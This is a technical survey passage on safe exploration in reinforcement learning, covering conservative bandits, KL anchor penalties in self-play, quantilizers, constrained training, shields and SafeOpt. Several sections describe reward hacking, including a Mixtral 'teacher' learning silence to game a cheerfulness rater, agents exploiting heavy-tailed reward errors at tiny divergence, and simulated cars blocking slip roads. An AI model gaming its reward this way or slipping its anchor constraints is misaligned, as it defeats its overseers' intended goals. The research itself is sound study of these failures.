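The first pull can therefore come in round 10, after nine baseline rounds. That pull uses the whole budget, so if the learner still can't rule out a payout of 0, the next pull has to wait until round 20. In general, the first pull can come in round 1/α, whatever the baseline is worth, so an allowed loss of 5% delays it until round 20.

Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, applies this rule in three steps.

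1. It finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB1 does.
2. It calculates a cautious budget, in which that arm and every other arm it has tried count only at their lower confidence bounds.
3. It plays the arm if this budget would not fall below zero, and otherwise plays the baseline.

Caution makes learning slow at first. Suppose the new arm's payouts average 0.6. With the simplest confidence bound in the paper and a 1% chance of error, the lower bound on that average stays at 0 until the algorithm has pulled the arm about 100 times, which happens around round 1,000. After that, exploration speeds up, because the algorithm revalues all the earlier pulls at the new bound.

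For K alternative arms and n rounds, ordinary UCB has a worst-case regret of order √(nKL), where L is a logarithmic factor. The constraint adds a term of order KL/(αμ₀). In the worked case 1/(αμ₀) is 20, and with an allowed loss of 1% it would be 200. But this term grows only logarithmically with n, so over a long run it becomes small compared with √(nKL). A simpler plan, which plays the baseline until it has built up enough margin to explore without restriction, multiplies the regret rather than adding to it.

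Wu and colleagues also proved that every algorithm that meets the constraint must sometimes incur a penalty of order K/(αμ₀), so no other method could reduce the penalty by more than the logarithmic factor. In a simulation with a baseline of 0.5, one arm worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as unrestricted UCB. It did only slightly worse when it also had to learn the baseline's value.

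The loss is larger if payouts can follow any pattern, including one that an opponent chooses, rather than having fixed averages. For Wu and colleagues' algorithm, the extra term is then of order KL²/(αμ₀)², so the 20 in the worked case becomes 400. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

Later papers change the constraint. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the baseline's choice vary from round to round. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) considers checking the total only at set times, such as every few days. If the checks came every ten rounds, the learner in the worked case could explore in round 1 and make up the loss in the next nine.

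The original guarantee concerns true averages, so bad luck can still push actual rewards below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) therefore applies the limit to actual rewards, with health care and investment in mind. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) keeps the limit on averages but adds a reserve, a fixed shortfall that the operator accepts in advance. A reserve of 0.45 would allow the first exploratory pull in round 1. Earlier data can improve the learner's estimates but don't add to its budget.

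### When an action changes what comes next

A bandit learner can always start rebuilding its exploration budget by returning to the baseline policy. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this may fail when actions have lasting effects. An exploratory action can be harmless in itself but lead to a state where even the baseline policy gets little reward, so returning to it doesn't immediately rebuild the budget.

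Defining what the agent must match is also harder. Garcelon and colleagues compared the expected reward of the sequence of policies the agent has used with that of running the baseline from the start. They rejected a limit on rewards actually received, because even the best policy could break it through bad luck. They also rejected an average over everything the learning algorithm might have done, because the agent sees only one run.

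Their algorithm works in phases. At the start of each phase, it computes an optimistic policy and a cautious estimate of that policy's performance. If the constraint would still hold under that estimate, it runs the optimistic policy for the phase. Otherwise it runs the baseline. They conclude from their regret bounds that the constraint doesn't prevent the agent from learning well. But they assume the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy, which rules out permanent damage.

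*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) sets a stricter limit by requiring the expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in every episode, so earlier good episodes can't offset a very bad one. All these rules restrict the agent while it learns, but *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains that they don't restrict the final policy, which may be far from the baseline.

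### Bonuses and budgets in self-play

Count-based theory extends to two-player games. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) counts each combination of a state and both players' actions, and keeps two values for it, one with the bonus added and one with the bonus subtracted. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the lower value is optimistic for the second player, so each player explores using the value that is optimistic for them. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) uses the same counts for a learner that also estimates where actions lead. With 20 actions per side, each state has 400 combinations to count, so neither method could handle Go directly.

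In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games*, Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025) added RND to TiZero, a large self-play program. TiZero learns eleven-a-side football first through drills of increasing difficulty, then through games against its latest and earlier versions. All players on the team share one bonus, which depends on the state of the whole match. TiZero already rewards entropy, which makes its players vary their actions. RND also rewards them for reaching unusual match situations.

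Baghi and colleagues report that RND improved sample efficiency by 13.3% per training phase. Against a rule-based opponent that the agents had met less often in training, the RND team also shot more accurately and varied less from game to game. These training runs lasted days, compared with 40 days for the original TiZero, so the gain might shrink in a longer run, as Go-Exploit's did. Faster learning doesn't show that the bonus exposes blind spots of the kind found in KataGo.

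An exploration bonus can stop a game from being zero-sum, because two copies that are both rewarded for novelty can both gain by reaching strange positions, even if neither is playing well. Training against frozen earlier versions avoids this, because a frozen opponent no longer learns to collect the bonus.

Conservative rules are harder to apply to self-play. Garcelon and colleagues assume an environment that stays the same, while a self-play opponent changes throughout training. Two equal copies of an agent also average zero reward in a zero-sum game however they play, so a limit set as a percentage of the baseline's reward would leave no budget for exploration. Developers could instead measure the agent's win rate against a fixed set of opponents. A baseline that wins half of those games would be worth 0.5, as in the worked case, but the limit would not cover games against other opponents.

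## How can self-play be held close to behaviour people know?

Developers can limit an agent's behaviour by penalising it for departing from a fixed policy, called the anchor policy. Conservative rules, by contrast, leave the agent's final policy unrestricted. The anchor usually comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict what people did in recorded games. The agent can still try unusual actions, but only those whose extra value outweighs the penalty.

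### The anchor penalty

Let h(a) be the anchor's probability for action a, Q(a) the action's estimated value, and p(a) the agent's own probability. The agent maximises

Σ p(a) Q(a) − λ Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / h(a) )

The first sum is the average value. The second is the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the anchor, and the weight λ is the penalty for each unit of divergence. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

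The solution takes only a few lines, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows. Raising p(a) slightly changes the total at a rate of

Q(a) − λ ln( p(a) / h(a) ) − λ

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the agent can raise one only by lowering another. At the best policy no such transfer helps, which means that this rate is the same for every action. Solving for p(a) gives

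p(a) = h(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent therefore multiplies each action's anchor probability by the exponential of its value over the weight. With a very large λ it copies the anchor, and with a very small one it nearly always takes the most valuable action. An action to which the anchor gives zero probability keeps zero at any weight.

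Unlike the priors in AlphaZero's search, which change with each new network, the anchor stays the same throughout training.

### How sharply the limit gives way

Suppose the anchor chooses a common action 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time. The common action has a value of 0.5, and the rare one has a value of 0.6.

| Weight λ | Agent's probability for the rare action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% |
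| 0.05 | 6.9% |
| 0.03 | 22% |
| 0.02 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% |

Halving the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the agent's behaviour little, but halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 makes the agent abandon the common action almost completely. This happens because the penalty has a maximum of λ × ln(100), or 4.6λ, which applies when the agent always takes the rare action. Doing so gains the agent about 0.1 in value. At a weight of 0.1 the maximum penalty is 0.46, far more than the gain, but at 0.01 it is only 0.046.

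Making the action much rarer raises this ceiling only slowly. In the example, the penalty keeps the rare action less likely than the other until the weight falls to 0.022, where the two become equally likely. If the anchor took the rare action once in a million times instead of once in a hundred, making it 10,000 times rarer, that weight would fall only to 0.007, about a third of its previous value.

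The effect of the weight also depends on the scale of the values. If the gap between the two actions were 1 instead of 0.1, a weight of 0.1 would give the rare action 99.6%. If a developer tunes λ early in training, when the agent knows of no action much better than the anchor's, the same λ may let the agent move far from the anchor once it discovers one. A mistaken value also has the same effect in the formula as a correct one.

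### Search that predicts people better

In chess and Go, a moderate pull towards human play can make a program both stronger and more human-like. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started from networks trained only to imitate people. For chess they used Maia, a set of networks each trained on about ten million online games from one rating band. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. Such networks tend to play worse than the people they imitate, probably because strong players look ahead and the networks pick each move in one step.

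Jacob and colleagues used the human network as the prior in a search of 50 passes per move, and varied the constant c that sets the prior's influence. In chess, the Maia network for players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves without search. Adding search raised this to 54.3% with c at 2, but lowered it to 52.4% with c at 0.5, which gives the values more weight. The corresponding figures in Go were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. The gains are small but well outside the margin of error, which is about 0.1 points. At suitable settings, the search also won more than 85% of its games against the network alone.

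Earlier research on Maia found that search made its predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues think their result differs because the earlier research used a standard engine's settings, which give the human prior less weight. The best setting also depended on the players' ratings. The network for players rated 1100 to 1199 did best with a stronger pull towards the prior.

### Why Diplomacy needs human conventions

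In a two-player game like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can win without understanding its opponent's habits. An equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent, and self-play can in principle find one. Diplomacy differs because it has seven players, and one who never cooperates rarely does well. They compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from the moves.

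Many conventions for cooperating can work, and nothing in self-play favours the ones people use. The Hanabi agents, for instance, developed private hint codes. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a four-way stop, where self-driving cars trained only with one another could agree perfectly on who goes first but use a rule that no human driver follows.

DORA, an earlier agent that learned Diplomacy by self-play from scratch, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it did well with copies of itself but poorly with other agents, and it predicted only 29.1% of human orders. Starting self-play from a model trained to imitate humans helps, but the agent still drifts away from human play as training continues, so it needs anchoring to human play throughout training.

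Jacob and colleagues built this pull into a method called piKL. Ordinary tree search does not suit a game of simultaneous moves, so piKL starts from hedge, a procedure in which all players repeatedly adjust their policies to one another's choices. In each round, piKL does the following:

1. It keeps the average value Q(a) that each action would have earned against the choices the others have made so far.
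2. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp( (Q(a) + λ ln h(a)) / (κ + λ) ), where κ is a temperature that shrinks as the rounds go on.
3. It draws an action for every player and updates the averages.

As κ approaches zero, the expression in step 2 becomes the anchor formula above. Here the values depend on the other players, whose policies follow the same rule.

With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Jacob and colleagues also proved that the divergence from the anchor stays below roughly D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. This bound is loose, since with rewards of at most 1 and λ at 0.1 it allows 10 nats, enough for the agent to always take an action that the anchor takes once in 22,000 times. The evidence that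 piKL plays like people therefore comes from its predictions of human orders, and the likeness is partly due to a separate restriction, which limits the search to at most 30 likely actions per player, drawn from the human imitator.

### Diplodocus

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used piKL inside the self-play loop. Their agent, Diplodocus, learns its own policy and value networks, while the human anchor policy stays fixed throughout training.

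They also replaced the single weight with a range. In each round of the search, every player draws a weight at random, so some follow human convention closely and others rely more on calculation. Diplodocus-High trained with weights of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. In matches, the search drew from four weights between 0.0001 and 0.1, but the agent chose its own orders with the lowest. It thus modelled the other players as playing roughly like people and tried to respond well to them. On the first turn it used larger weights, which made its openings more varied and more human.

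A weight of 0.0001 barely restrains the agent. Once the search has settled, an advantage of one percentage point multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by e¹⁰⁰. Diplodocus stays compatible with people in a match mostly because of its model of the other players and its use of networks trained under stronger penalties.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. With seven players, an even share of the score is 14.3%.

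| Player | Rank among 43 | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ranking covers participants with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of the opposition. The margins are one standard error, so, as Bakhtin and colleagues say, the result doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. But it puts the agent at expert level and well above DORA. Three expert players who judged the games without knowing which agent was which all named a Diplodocus version as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

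BRBot learned the best response to a fixed model that imitated human players. In a larger test among programs, it scored 18%, against 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot learned to exploit blunders that the imitator makes but people mostly avoid. An agent kept close to human play during self-play trains against opponents that play in a human style but make fewer mistakes.

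In Diplomacy, the reward is the actual score, so the anchor only has to supply conventions. The task is harder when the reward is faulty and developers rely on the anchor to prevent harm.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the AI safety institute MIRI, proposed a different limit for this case in her 2016 paper *Quantilizers*. Her example is an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't include avoiding trades that cause a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by estimated value and, instead of taking the best one, chooses at random from the top fraction q of the anchor's choices, in proportion to the anchor's probabilities.

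This limits expected harm to at most 1/q times the anchor's, however badly the designers have specified the goal. With q at 10%, the quantilizer discards nine tenths of the anchor's probability and multiplies the rest by ten, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the anchor. If the anchor causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000.

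In the earlier example, a 10% quantilizer takes the rare action 10% of the time, whether its value is 0.6 or 600. An anchor penalty sets no such limit, because it penalizes KL divergence, which is an average over actions, while the quantilizer limits each action separately. A 10% quantilizer diverges from its anchor by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If the anchor gives an action a one-in-a-million probability, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, but another policy with the same 2.3 nats of divergence can take it about 20% of the time.

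The bound weakens quickly over repeated decisions. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 successive moves at 10%, a particular sequence of moves can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the anchor. Quantilizing whole plans instead keeps the factor at ten, but then the agent can use only plans that the anchor would produce reasonably often. Critics object that this leaves little room for useful optimisation, which is a serious problem for self-play. A plan like the cyclic attack on KataGo might take dozens of moves that are each unlikely under a human anchor, so a quantilizer strict enough to be reassuring would almost never find it.

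### When the anchor is only a guess about people

Both limits assume that the anchor behaves acceptably. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an anchor learned by imitation may not, because it has to guess what people would do in situations missing from its data. A careful imitator can't rule out some actions that its demonstrators would never take, so it gives those actions some probability. The agent can then learn to favour them while staying close to the anchor.

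An agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the people. Suppose the people never take a particular action, but the imitator gives it a 1% probability. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator, which considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

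1. Take any program that describes how the demonstrators behave. A second program can match it until some event that has never happened before, and pursue maximum reward afterwards.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, say 20. The imitator therefore starts with a weight on it about a million times smaller than on the first.
3. Data from before the event fit both programs equally well, so no amount of such data changes this ratio.
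4. When the event occurs, the agent can switch to pursuing reward. The switch costs about 20 bits of divergence in total, however long the agent then goes on.

Those 20 bits, spread over a million later actions, come to 0.00002 bits per action, which looks like almost perfect imitation. The total is this low only if both the event and the goal have short descriptions. "Maximise the reward signal" is a very short description of a goal. With more training data, the simplest event that is still new needs a longer description, but that length grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

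Cohen and colleagues then ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student. The agent, which also started from Mixtral, played a teacher and earned reward when a second program rated the student's replies as cheerful. The agent had a fixed divergence budget for each conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

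An agent with a budget of 10 nats can always follow a pattern that its anchor produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even that small a share of real conversations. When they lengthened the conversation but kept the total budget the same, silences were as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, so a low divergence per word offers little assurance. They had also tried the usual fixed penalty but could not find a good weight. The agent either never started learning or ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy, as in the two-action example.

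The experiment supports only part of the theory. The idealised imitator can't be built, and the result doesn't show that reward-maximising plans are usually simple, because silence is a simple behaviour that happened to earn a high reward. The experiment included only a few training runs, and the resulting behaviour was rude rather than dangerous. But it does show an agent changing its behaviour completely with only a small divergence.

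Cohen and colleagues keep KL divergence but change the anchor. If the anchor were the trusted people themselves, the agent could never take an action that they never take. The proposed anchor is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one explanation gives an action 10% and another gives it zero, the imitator uses zero. The leftover probability becomes the chance that the agent stops and asks a person for help. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the people themselves. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and an agent held close to it may miss much of what self-play could discover.

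### Rewards that are occasionally enormous

A faulty reward can defeat the penalty even when the anchor is exactly right. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error, and ask how often the error is extreme. Very large values are rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, but their probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

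Suppose the chance that the anchor's behaviour earns a reward above t is 1/t³. A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion times. If the agent raises this to once in a thousand, its average reward rises by at least about 1, while the divergence is only about 0.013 nats. If it instead gets a reward above a million once in a million times, its average reward rises by as much, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. By seeking ever larger and rarer reward errors, the agent can reach any average reward with practically no divergence, while its true usefulness stays at the anchor's level.

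The trick stops working when the tail is lighter. If the chance of a reward above t falls as e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires about 1 nat of divergence however large t is. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty enough makes the agent arbitrarily useful when errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit.

They then looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers, and mostly found light ones. The best answer found by an adversarial search scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. An agent that gave this answer 1% of the time would use 13 nats of divergence to gain only 0.02 in reward, which is too little to make the answer worth giving. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible answers. The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training would find them.

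Limiting the reward blocks this failure. Board games have such a limit, since no game of Go can earn more than the reward for a win. But a limit can also mislead, because a trading agent whose reward is confined to a fixed range has no reason to take huge gains or losses into account. Limiting the reward also doesn't prevent the other failures. The seekers in hide-and-seek learned to ride boxes even though their reward was at most 1 per time step.

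### Penalising the states an agent visits

An agent can also stay close to its anchor in every choice and still reach states the anchor never reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that doses insulin in a simulated patient. Its reward includes the cost of the insulin, so it learns to give slightly less each time. Every dose looks normal, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

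They propose to compare how often the agent and the anchor visit each state, or each combination of state and action. They also replace KL divergence with a measure called χ² (chi-squared), which is

Σ μ(s)² / μ₀(s) − 1

where μ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s and μ₀(s) is the anchor's share. Suppose the agent spends 20% of its time in a state where the anchor spends 1%. The KL divergence is 0.43 nats and χ² is 3.6. If the anchor spends only 0.01% of its time there, the KL divergence roughly triples to 1.3 nats, while χ² rises to about 400.

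This steep rise supports a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the reward and the true goal in the anchor's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the agent does better than the anchor on the true goal if its reward rises by more than √((1 − r²) χ²) standard deviations. With r at 0.8, the reward has to rise by more than about 1.1 standard deviations when χ² is 3.6, and by more than 12 when χ² is 400. They also show that penalties on actions alone can't give such a guarantee in general.

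Visits to each state can't be counted directly in a large problem, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the agent's states from the anchor's. The agent loses reward in states that this network classifies with high confidence as the agent's own. The table gives the true reward in four simulations, where higher is better.

| Task | Anchor | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
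|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the traffic task, a few automated cars share a motorway with simulated human drivers, and the anchor is a common model of how people drive. The reward is average speed. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic already on the motorway could move fast, and the cars behind them waited indefinitely. A penalty on actions was enough to prevent this, and the penalty on visited states added little. In the insulin task, where small changes accumulate, the action penalty did not improve on the anchor, but the state penalty improved on it by a large margin.

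Laidlaw and colleagues tried several weights, and each figure is the median of five runs at the weight that did best on the true reward. A developer who has only the faulty reward can't choose the weight that way. They could instead derive a weight from the theory, but they would have to estimate r to do so.

Kwa and colleagues reply that KL divergence stays weak against heavy-tailed errors even when it compares visited states. χ² divergence works better against these errors. In the example with rewards above 1,000, raising an outcome's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand gives a χ² divergence of about 1,000, and the divergence grows as the agent aims for rarer outcomes.

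Unlike in these simulations, the states an agent reaches in self-play also depend on its opponent. Records of human games contain the positions that arise between two humans. If the opponent no longer plays like a human, an agent that plays exactly like one will still reach positions outside those records, and the penalty would apply to them.

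## How can exploration be kept out of forbidden actions?

An anchor penalty discourages unusual actions, but an agent still takes one if its estimated value is high enough. Some actions do damage that no later reward can make up for, so developers need a limit on them that doesn't depend on the agent's value estimates. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that in a dangerous environment, an agent that explores enough to master every possible environment eventually gets itself destroyed or incapacitated.

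### What happens to an agent that tries everything

The theorem covers agents that must be able to learn any environment a computer program could describe, including environments with permanent traps. Such an agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward always approaches the best still possible from its current position. It can meet this standard even after falling into a trap, because no policy could do better from inside.

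The theorem also assumes that the real environment has no "heaven", a course of action that earns almost the maximum reward from some point on. Under these assumptions, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent acting in the real world normally has that ability.

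The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan seven times and never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the eighth attempt and pays the maximum reward forever after it. A program could describe this environment, and everything the agent has seen is consistent with it.
3. In that environment, the agent would miss the maximum reward forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such plan infinitely often.
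4. If one of the plans destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 1,000, the agent has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 attempts.

The theorem doesn't predict how long this takes, and it doesn't apply to agents that stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a second action never gives any reward. Otherwise, the second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Trying it once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action still gives no reward at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that it never will, and another try would lower the expected value to 0.46 or less. An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs therefore stops trying the second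 action. It may miss a large reward, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will be destroyed.

Ordinary self-play programs are not asymptotically optimal in this sense either. AlphaZero, for example, can go an entire training run without exploring a move that has a tiny prior. The theorem matters more for agents with access to real systems, especially if their designers want them to keep learning in any environment.

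Developers can avoid its conclusion by stopping the agent from trying everything or by putting the harmful event out of the agent's reach. The first approach requires information that the agent can't safely collect for itself. For example, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent with no other information can only guess which is which.

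### A budget for expected cost

In constrained training, the designers define a cost as well as a reward, such as 1 for each collision, and set a limit d on the expected cost per episode. A common method is to have the agent maximise

expected reward − λ · (expected cost − d)

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the training program adds η · (measured cost − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and never lets λ fall below zero. The price therefore rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

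Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode and a robot finds a shortcut that earns 2 extra points but raises collisions from 0.1 to 0.5. The shortcut remains worthwhile until λ reaches 2/0.4, or 5. With η at 0.5, λ grows by 0.2 per batch, so it takes 25 batches to reach 5 from zero. If each batch has 100 episodes, the robot has about 1,250 collisions before it stops taking the shortcut.

Achiam, Held and colleagues tried to avoid this delay in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Their method allows only a small change of policy at each update, measured by KL divergence, and looks for the best policy within that range that is also estimated to meet the cost limit. If the agent starts within its budget, it should then stay close to it throughout training. They also proved a bound on how far an update can overshoot, which is

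√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest allowed divergence, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the new policy's choices can change the expected cost in any one state. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 ε, which is too loose to reassure anyone about a serious accident. The method's practical value therefore depends on how well it does in experiments, and it still allows violations during learning.

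An average budget also treats very different risks alike. One scratch every 10 episodes, with a safety cost of 1, uses up a budget of 0.1, and so does one disaster every 1,000 episodes, with a safety cost of 100. The agent also learns what causes collisions largely by colliding. Some later methods guarantee that the agent respects limits while it learns, even when it doesn't know them at first. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the two most relevant methods assume that the agent already knows a policy that is safe with some margin, that it can observe the safety costs, and that it regularly returns to a starting state.

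### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The designers write the safety rules in formal logic and supply a simplified model of everything the environment might do in response to an action. A program then works out before training which states are safe:

1. It removes every state that breaks a rule.
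2. It removes every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no more states to remove.

During training, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states. The agent can explore freely among these actions.

The second step matters because an action can make a violation unavoidable before it happens. One example in the paper is a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, and its valve adds up to 2 litres per second when open and must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close, which would make the tank overflow. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening above 94 litres.

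Unlike constrained training, a shield can prevent violations from the first step. But the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the valve actually adds 3 litres per second, the shield will let the agent open it at 94 litres and the tank will overflow. The designers must also be able to state what they want to forbid, which is easy for a water level but very hard for "don't cause a market crash". Checking all the states is also difficult, because ten quantities with 100 possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations.

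Board games meet these requirements almost perfectly. AlphaZero gives every illegal move a probability of zero, which is in effect a very simple shield. Shields also suit self-play because they are designed for the worst case, so a change in the opponent's strategy doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the model includes everything the opponent can do. If developers remove the shield after training, however, the agent may take actions the shield used to block, because it never experienced their consequences.

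### Widening a safe set

If no model is available, the agent can start from a few options known to be safe and extend the range cautiously. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which does this for problems such as choosing the settings of a medical device. SafeOpt needs a safety limit h, at least one safe starting option, and a limit L on how fast the outcome can change between neighbouring options.

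SafeOpt keeps a confidence interval for the outcome of every option. It adds an option x′ to the safe set if, for some option x already in the set,

l(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h

where l(x) is the lower end of the interval for x. Even if x is as bad as its lower bound, and the outcome worsens from there as fast as L allows, x′ still respects the limit.

Suppose the option is a drug dose, the outcome is a safety score that must stay at or above 0, and the score can change by at most 0.1 per milligram. Tests at 20 mg put the score between 0.5 and 0.7. Even from 0.5, the score can't fall below 0 within 5 mg, so every dose from 15 to 25 mg is safe. SafeOpt then tests 25 mg, and the interval there narrows to between 0.2 and 0.4. The lower bound of 0.2 extends the safe set by 2 mg, to 27 mg. If a test at 27 mg then gives a lower bound of 0.1, the set grows to 28 mg. The steps become smaller as the score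 approaches the limit.

SafeOpt narrows the safe options to those that might be the best and those whose results might enlarge the safe set, then tests the one with the widest confidence interval. If its assumptions hold, it avoids testing any unsafe option with a probability the designer chooses, and it gets close to the best option it can reach safely.

The option SafeOpt finds may not be the best overall. If doses between 32 and 35 mg are unsafe and the ideal dose is 40 mg, SafeOpt will never find it. The guarantee also fails if L, the assumed limit on how fast the score can change, is too low, and the agent can't find the true limit without dangerous tests. Setting L much too high is safe but slows the search, because each result then shows fewer neighbouring options to be safe.

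A safe action may also lead to a state where every further action is unsafe. Cohen and colleagues list two responses from earlier research. The agent can take only actions that will probably let it return to its current state, or only actions that will probably lead to states similar to those it has observed. In self-play, the safe set would also have to shrink whenever the opponent changes, because the earlier scores would be out of date.

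### Asking a mentor

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action from someone who knows to avoid it. In the paper with the theorem, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is likely to let a mentor choose the next few actions. Otherwise it takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They prove that Mentee's reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's and that the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

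One experiment tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Even a weak mentor can therefore be useful if it avoids the most harmful mistakes, though Mentee can still walk into a trap when it follows its own mistaken estimate.

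*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that remaining risk with an agent that keeps its most probable models of the world, adding models until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95%. The agent then chooses the plan with the best worst case among these models. Suppose a new action is worth 0.9 under a model with a probability of 60% and 0.1 under one with a probability of 36%, while a familiar action is worth 0.5 under every model. The new action is worth at least 0.576 on average, so an agent that maximizes average value would take it. The pessimistic agent compares the new action's worst case, 0.1, with 0.5 and takes the familiar action.

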